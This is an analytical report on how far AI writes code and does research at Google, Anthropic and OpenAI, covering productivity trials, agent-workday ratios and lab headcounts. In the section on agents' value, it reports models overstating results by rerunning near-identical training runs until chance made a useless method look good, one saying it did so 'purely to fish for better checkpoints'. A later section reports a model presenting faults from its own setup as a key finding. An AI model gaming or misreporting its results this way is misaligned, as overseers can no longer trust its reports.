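
### The companies' figures

Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the share in October 2024 as 25 percent. EconoTimes still cited the April figure on October 21, 2026. These percentages cover the whole company, including search and advertising. Google DeepMind employs a small part of Google's staff, so the share of its own code written by AI could be much higher or lower.

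Anthropic staff have given different figures for the share of the company's code that AI writes. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code elsewhere in the company. A company spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, later said "90%-plus" on a podcast, according to TechSpot.

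The best-defined figure comes from *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders say 90 percent or more because they include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure covers only merged lines that Anthropic's tracking system can attribute to Claude, and the system has gaps. People did not write all of the remaining lines, because other software generated some of them automatically.

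The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that its models were "authoring or co-authoring" a percentage of its code similar to Anthropic's, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. "Co-authoring" could include changes that a person mostly wrote. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon said that AI wrote 100 percent of his code, but he was describing only his own work.

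| Company | Date | AI's share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generates and engineers approve |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines attributed to Claude |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company, not defined further |
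| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude |
| Anthropic | 2026 | 90% or more | Leaders' estimates, including scripts and experiments |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | Similar to Anthropic's | Code that models author or co-author |

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives AI's share of merged code only as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The table shows that the share rose steeply within each company, but it can't be used to rank the companies because Anthropic's 80 percent and Google's 75 percent measure different things.

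### The prediction of 90 percent

In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

Six months later, ITPro judged that the prediction had not come true, citing figures of more than 25 percent at Google and about 30 percent at Microsoft. That is fair if Amodei meant the whole software industry. In September 2025 Amodei defended the prediction by saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A few weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

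Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this even for Anthropic. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, relied on public statements and private conversations, some with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the company's merged lines of code and that only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. If the count included all code that had been of any use, such as scripts that ran once, Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. Honest figures for the same company could therefore differ widely depending on which code they included.

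Redwood would count code from the kind of work that employees do or might otherwise have done, even if nobody would have found the time for it without AI. It would exclude code that models write as practice during training, which at an AI lab could far exceed all other code. By this standard, Redwood expected the prediction to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

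The figures since then have come close to that forecast. In month fourteen, Anthropic could attribute more than 80 percent of merged lines to Claude, and the true share may have been near 90 percent because its tracking had gaps. On Redwood's preferred measure, Amodei was too optimistic by at least half a year. But anyone who concluded from the missed deadline that humans would keep doing most of the programming was further off. Redwood had asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and say what it included, and the footnote in *When AI builds itself* largely does both.

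Amodei also said in September 2025 that people had thought the prediction false "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". A company whose AI writes 90% of its code may still need more than a tenth of its engineers, because they can direct agents and check their work, and because the amount of code isn't fixed.

### Eight times as many lines

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Anthropic, the number of lines per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own.

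The baseline for this comparison varies. Elsewhere, the same article measures the eightfold rise against the 2021–2025 average, and *RSI Is the New AGI* measures it from the first quarter of 2023. Using 2023 instead of 2024 makes little difference because output per engineer was flat in those years, but including 2025 does matter. If engineers merged twice as much code in 2025 as in each of the previous four years, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be a 9.6-fold rise since 2024.

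Combining the eightfold rise with Claude's share of the code gives a rough check on whether AI has replaced human programming or added to it. Let the typical engineer's merged code in 2024 be one unit, nearly all of it without Claude. In 2026 the figure is eight units:

- written by Claude: 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 units
- not attributed to Claude: 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units

On these figures, the lines not attributed to Claude grew in number by about 60 percent, while their share of the total fell from nearly all to a fifth.

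The figure of 1.6 units is approximate, because Anthropic gives the share only as "more than" 80 percent. At 87.5 percent the remainder would be exactly one unit, and at 90 percent it would be 0.8, a small decline. The 80 percent also covers the whole codebase over one month, while the eightfold rise is for a typical engineer over a quarter. The 1.6 units include automatically generated code and any of Claude's lines that the tracking system missed, so people may have typed far less. One employee quoted in the article had written no code for about five months.

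Despite these uncertainties, at most one of the eight units could have replaced code that the engineer used to write, even if Claude had written all eight. The other seven are additional. Anthropic's staff would otherwise have skipped some of this work, such as building tools to explore data or cleaning up old code. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the estimate doesn't mean that it gained four years of research.

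Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity, not quality. AI can also write more lines than a job needs. Nolan cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy's complaint that models over-complicate code and leave unused parts behind. Many at Anthropic thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

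A high AI share of the code can go with a modest gain in productivity. If AI writes 90 percent of the code, each engineer is ten times as productive only if engineers still write as much themselves as before and AI's lines are worth as much as theirs. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines, as before, and an agent adds 900 lines that are each worth a twentieth as much. Together they are worth as much as 145 of the engineer's own lines, a gain of 45 percent. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that a 90 percent share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

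Code review keeps out bad code, but it doesn't ensure that the merged code is worth much. A program for viewing experiment results can be flawless and still save its users only a few minutes a week. This weakens an objection from a reader of Redwood's post, who argued that the gain should be at least fourfold because a good company only merges good code.

### Timing developers with and without AI

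Researchers can time the same kind of work with and without AI instead of counting lines of code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind, done for METR. The 16 open-source developers in the trial had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most of the developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude models.

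Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. The slowdown is no longer a good estimate of AI's effect on programmers, because the tools date from February to June 2025 and the developers knew their code unusually well. Their mistaken beliefs are still a reason to be cautious about programmers' estimates of their own gains.

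In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. An update in February (METR 2026) reported that the original developers now finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new developers took 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

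METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

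Suppose, for example, that AI saves 10 percent of the time on six of ten equally long tasks and 60 percent on the other four. The average saving is 30 percent, but if developers keep the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, it will find a saving of 10 percent. The actual bias is probably smaller, since METR thinks the problem affected a minority of tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some sign of the same pattern within the data. The speedup was 6 percent overall but 12 percent on tasks for which developers had predicted a large benefit.

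Agents also made it harder to measure how long each task takes. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long the first one took. METR is considering running shorter experiments with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work always or never with AI, but then the developers keenest on AI would be even less willing to join.

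### From code to research output

Even an accurate figure for time saved on coding would not measure the gain in research, because the code still has to pass through the rest of the organisation. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million records of programming, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms to compare earlier and later adopters of AI coding tools. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain showed up in the firms' software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was review. It took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. Anthropic also reports that its engineers struggle to review code as fast as Claude can write it.

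Anthropic's own estimates are consistent with AI increasing code output much more than it speeds up research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. At the time, Claude wrote most of the code, and engineers had recently been merging eight times as much code as before.

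From August to October 2026, a small METR team reviewed Anthropic's data on model performance, computing and staffing and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other labs. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the findings.

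So a code share above 80 percent is compatible with research that is barely faster and with research that is nearly three times as fast. The share shows that AI has taken over the writing of code, and roughly when, but it doesn't give analysts a multiplier for adjusting a lab's headcount. It is most useful as a warning about comparing headcounts over time. A researcher at Anthropic in early 2025 and one in mid-2026 were doing different jobs, but a headcount series that spans those dates counts them as the same.

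AI's share of a lab's code is becoming less useful as a measure because it can't rise above 100 percent. Once AI writes nearly all of the code, agents could do ten times as much work without changing the figure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the research and development AI performs. By that measure, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work at Anthropic (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

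## AI's share of the research

Whether Claude "leads" a quarter of Anthropic's research depends on how people divide research into tasks and what they mean by leading one. Epoch AI defines both by listing research tasks and rating each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task, but a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At 4, which Epoch AI labels "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI admits that its ratings are quite subjective. A simple count of tasks would also give a ten-minute job the same weight as one that takes a week.

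OpenAI has classified what its researchers' agents do using six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Its *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, breaks down the agents' tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

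Agents therefore do most of the building, including more than 80 percent of merged code at Anthropic, and a growing part of the running. In designing experiments and analysing results, they can match or beat skilled people if someone else has chosen the problem and defined success. People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Agents can also write up results, but usually not well enough for anyone to publish them unchecked. When Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

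AI's share of research can mean its share of the working time, the tasks, the decisions or the output. That share has grown most in working time and least in decisions. Output is so hard to measure that estimates of the gain in output at a single lab differ by a factor of more than two.

### Three agent-days for every human day

Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked less in total than the people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about three quarters of the combined working time.

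eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. A researcher can run several agents at once, and those agents can start others, all of which count. Four agents that run side by side for six hours add up to three agent-workdays, even if all four are trying the same fix.

Researchers at the same lab differ widely in how much they use agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, up from modest use at the start of the year. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth, roughly twelve times as much. If both get a similar amount of research per dollar, the lab would lose far more research if the heavy user left, but a headcount counts each as one researcher.

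OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the others. A narrower definition could raise the ratio. For example, if the organisation had 1,000 people but only 600 did research in a strict sense, and those 600 ran all the agents, each would have 5.2 agent-workdays per working day instead of 3.1. OpenAI's records also miss some agent use, so the true ratio is probably a little higher under either definition.

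The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose with it. But OpenAI's computing capacity also grew significantly, and extra chips would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

The fall in requests for help is better evidence that agents have replaced some human work rather than only added to it. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they did not move to another channel run by people. Agents now answer these questions, and the engineers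 who used to answer them do other work, with no change in headcount.

On longer tasks, agents still depend on people. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, excluding tasks whose outcome it couldn't establish, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI counted how many tasks had interventions, but not how long the interventions took. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent during a six-hour task, the agent still does most of the work, although it might have failed without the correction.

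Based on such data, OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide which systems to scale up.

### What an agent's day is worth

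OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is a real value for *n* in the elasticity formula 1/(1 + *wn*). With *n* fixed, the result depends only on *w*, the value of one agent-workday in human days.

| Value of an agent-workday, in human days (*w*) | Total labour per human workday, in human days | Elasticity of labour to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
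| 1 | 4.1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 0.10 |

If an agent's day is worth a tenth of a person's (*w* = 0.1), a lab that hires 10 percent more researchers gains 7.6 percent more research labour, and headcount is still a fair guide to changes in its effort. If an agent's day is worth as much as a person's (*w* = 1), the gain is only 2.4 percent. An outsider who knows OpenAI's ratio but not *w* can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

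Comparisons of what agents and people achieve give very different values of *w* for different tasks. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the one responsible, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, or a quarter of an agent-workday. The same work would normally take a person two to three days, so an agent-workday was worth 8 to 12 human days on that job. Anthropic chose the example to illustrate a success, so it does not show the average value of *w*.

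Anthropic also runs the same test on each new model, measuring how much it can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The faster program must still pass checks for correctness. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting program is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. They do show that models have improved quickly at a task with a fixed goal and an exact score, and that they now far outperform a person's day of work on such a task.

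In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that offers a fuller comparison. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment rates a supervision method by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers.

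Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, or about ten workdays between them. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, closed 97 percent. They ran for a total of 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour workdays, and used about $18,000 of computing. The agents therefore made 4.2 times the gain in about ten times the working time, which puts *w* at roughly 0.4.

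The estimate may undervalue the agents' days, because the last part of the gap may be much harder to close than the first. Or it may be too high, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. If research output means better models, 97 percent may overstate what the agents produced in their 100 days.

A lab's heavy use of agents is not evidence of a high *w*, because agents are cheap. The agents in the supervision project cost about $180 per workday. For a lab whose researchers each cost $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per workday, such agents would be worth running even if *w* were only 0.05.

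For inventing new methods, *w* may be close to zero. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new training technique. The testers compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

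Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone would have had to check everything the models submitted, and any estimate of the value of an agent's day of work should account for that time.

Owen and Bye's test was hard, since most human researchers with the same chips would not have found a publishable technique either. It also used only one human invention, and both companies have released stronger models since. But newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still couldn't match its result, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem.

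A lab's average *w* therefore depends on its mix of tasks as well as on the model, and it is probably rising. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Even with *w* fixed at 0.1, the elasticity would fall to 0.24 if a lab ran 31 agent-workdays per human workday, ten times OpenAI's August figure.

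OpenAI's data on interventions suggest the opposite. If long tasks usually succeed only with some help from a person, each new researcher lets the lab make good use of more agents, so agents aren't simply extra staff. The elasticity would then be higher than the table shows, whatever the value of *w*. How long headcount remains informative depends partly on how soon agents can finish such tasks without help.

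### Who makes the research decisions

Anthropic has tested whether Claude would choose the next step in research better than its researchers do. It found 129 moments in Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview in April 2026 won 64 percent.

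The researcher had chosen poorly at all of these moments. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If both rates held generally, a model would make the better choice more than half the time only if more than two thirds of human choices were weak. A finding like the one Cunningham and colleagues cite, that a model chooses better than people more than half the time, depends on which moments the testers pick. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

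*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with outside experts over whole projects. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measures the last two. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and another AI agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. This agent is the same in every run, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

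Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same chip time and the same coding agent, but no AI help designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed, on average, about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40, making it 2.3 times as efficient (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. Models' efficiency in chip time has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate has not increased.

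This efficiency matters for headcount because better-chosen experiments require less computing. In a lab where chips are the bottleneck, an agent that needs half as many experiments has the same effect as doubling the chips, without adding staff. But Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people who worked without AI. They did not test whether an expert and a model together do better than the model alone, which determines how much one more researcher would add.

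None of the 540 model submissions that were classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent were tuned versions of existing recipes, 72 percent combined existing components, and 8 percent modified one. Tasks of this size may not call for invention, so the result can't show whether people are better at it.

The experts were better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results vary between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. In a research programme with hundreds of agents, this weakness could waste a great deal of computing on improvements that aren't real.

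TasteVal also gives the models a quick and exact score, which researchers often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of the tasks, so the models had to guess what counted as a good result and build their own tests. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts had worked with the score.

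Epoch AI's test of its own work is closer to those conditions. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't put AI 65 percent of the way to doing the job. Models may meet the easier requirements first, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

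One of Astra's mistakes shows why someone would have to check its work. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An agent that designs sensible experiments can still mistake a fault in its own setup for a finding, and a colleague who trusted the report might spend weeks following it up.

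In the November round, models again fell short of the employee standard, Hong reports, even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. In the October round, models had done better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions, but Hong and colleagues found that they struggled to turn these into workable experiments.

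Epoch AI's test understates automation in one respect. Before the October results, Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try and Epoch AI had begun to automate that step. If each task that AI learns to do well is removed from a test, the score will stay below 100 percent even as AI takes over more of the job. Epoch AI is also not a frontier lab, and graphic design is a small part of training models.

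The results of TasteVal and Epoch AI's test are compatible. Agents can be better than experts at finding the next experiment when someone has set the problem and a program can score the answer. They are less reliable when they have to work out what a good result is or notice that something has gone wrong. For AI research, I would give TasteVal more weight on experiment design, since its tasks are closer to what labs do, and Epoch AI's test more weight on whether a lab could leave agents unsupervised.

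There is less evidence on how well AI chooses research problems than on how well it does any other part of research. Anthropic has built a test in which models compare proposals for AI safety research and are scored on whether they agree with experienced researchers. The researchers themselves agree with the test's 92 answers only about 77 percent of the time, so even a model with excellent judgement might not score much higher. The test also doesn't measure whether the preferred project would have succeeded.

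Planning makes up a small share of agents' tokens at OpenAI, but this may understate how much agents influence what people study. A suggestion to switch research topics takes one sentence, while the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT. When exploring possible directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, so a person made the decision, but partly from a list the AI wrote. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

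### From more work to more research

In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, 130 employees from across its research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excluded extra work they took on because AI made it easier. The median estimate was about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview.

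Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers have overestimated their gains before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it much lower. Its author believes that reasonably well-informed Anthropic employees who have considered the matter in detail would say AI speeds up the staff's work by closer to 1.5 times than 4. This figure reports other people's opinions, but they had thought about the question for longer than a poll allows.

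Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa applies standard economic models to the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful.

Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by uplift. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (as a person's team or managers would judge it). A researcher who makes twenty plots in the time one used to take works much faster, but the gain in value is small if the team learns nothing new from nineteen of them. An analyst who wants to adjust a headcount for AI needs an estimate of the gain in value.

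Better models would be the most direct evidence that output has risen, but they arrive late. METR (2026) calls the pace of capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", because nobody can observe an improvement until a model has it. OpenAI's agents could therefore have tripled their working time over a summer without visibly improving its models until months later. Even after better models appear, analysts have to separate the agents' contribution from that of people and additional computing.

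Research as a whole may also speed up less than its individual tasks do. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about 1.2 times as much work if the saved hours were as productive as the others. They put most of the saved time back into research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent checking AI's output.

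Most of these scientists don't work at frontier labs, and some of their delays come from physical experiments that AI research doesn't need. But Anthropic describes a similar backlog, with its employees now producing far more ideas, tools and proposed projects than the company can pursue. A lab in this position gains little from more people who write code, and more from people who can choose between projects and check results.

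## Hiring and job postings at the frontier labs

A lab that is short of people to choose projects and check results has a reason to keep hiring, and Anthropic has kept hiring. It grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. Over the same 21 months, AI went from writing a few percent of the company's merged code to writing most of it. Agents haven't ended hiring there, but it is much harder to tell from outside how many of the new employees do research.

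### Where the counts come from

Both figures come from the registration filing Anthropic made before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives the same number for September. Investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing, so it is a better source than a leak to a newspaper. But no regulator vouches for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

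The bigger problem for a monitor is that the 5,300 figure covers the whole company, and neither EconoTimes nor Cameron reports how many of those people do research. Filings are even less useful for labs inside larger companies. Epoch AI's figures for Google and Meta come from annual filings and include everyone who works on search, advertising or social networks, so Google DeepMind could double its staff with hardly any effect on Google's total.

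Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles. The 950 is close to the 940 in the filing. Pasricha had earlier reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 within a year. Given Amodei's figures, that year was probably 2023.

Most figures for OpenAI come from the press. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter (Tetley, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the agency's questions, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*.

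The 4,500 figure is a usable estimate of OpenAI's headcount in early 2026, but the 8,000 is a target and doesn't belong in a series of headcounts unless someone reports that OpenAI has reached it. To reach it, OpenAI would have to add about 12 people a day for nine months, besides replacing everyone who left. That is ambitious but not absurd, since OpenAI would be growing about 2.1-fold a year, compared with a rate of about 1.9-fold between December 2024 and March 2026.

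Profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites are more up to date than most press reports and include job titles, so an analyst can try to separate researchers from other staff. But people write their own profiles, and some describe contract work as employment, some don't update their page for months after leaving, and some who work on confidential projects give only a vague title or have no profile. These errors matter less when tracking one lab over time than when comparing labs, unless the lab's staff change how they use the site.

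When the latest count is old, analysts have to extrapolate. Epoch AI assumes that staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. It also warns that a newly reported count may be months old. The assumption is sensible for estimating a lab's size, but the resulting estimate can't be used to detect a hiring freeze. If a lab that had been growing 2.7-fold a year stopped hiring, the estimate would still show uninterrupted growth and would be 64 percent too high after six months.

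### Has hiring slowed?

The filing allows a rough estimate of Anthropic's staff in September 2025, about halfway between the two counts. EconoTimes gives revenue per employee as $1.4 million for the twelve months to September 30, 2025, and just over $6.6 million for the following twelve. The later figure must be based on staff at the end of the period, because revenue in the last nine months alone was about $33 billion. Divided by $6.6 million, that gives 5,000 employees, far more than Anthropic's average for the year.

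If Anthropic calculated the earlier ratio in the same way, dividing its revenue for the year to September 2025 by $1.4 million gives its headcount that month. Anthropic took in $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $1.4 billion. Because sales were growing fast, revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was probably no more than half the first-half figure. The total was therefore between $2.6 billion and $3.1 billion, which implies roughly 1,800 to 2,300 employees.

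Anthropic's staff grew 2.3- to 2.9-fold in the year to September 2026, compared with 3.5-fold in 2023 and about threefold in 2024. The growth rate has fallen a little, as it usually does when a company gets bigger, but the number of people added in a year rose from about 200 to more than 3,000.

A less reliable count, from an update to Contrary Research's company page on February 6, 2026, gave Anthropic 4,155 employees. Steady growth would have put it at 2,600 to 3,100 in early February. If the higher number is right, the company roughly doubled its staff in four months and then added only 28 percent in the next eight. The number could include contractors or people who had not yet started, or Anthropic may have hired in a burst. An analyst who combined this count with the one in the filing would see hiring slow sharply in 2026 and might well attribute the slowdown to agents, which were taking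 over more of the work at the time.

The table also includes figures for OpenAI in 2024 from CIO and Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*. All the numbers are total headcounts.

| Lab | Date | Employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | Later in 2023 | 300 | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Filing |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 1,800–2,300 | Calculated from revenue per employee |
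| Anthropic | February 2026 | 4,155, probably too high | Contrary Research |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | About 5,300 | Filing |
| OpenAI | Start of 2024 | About 770 | CIO and Leader |
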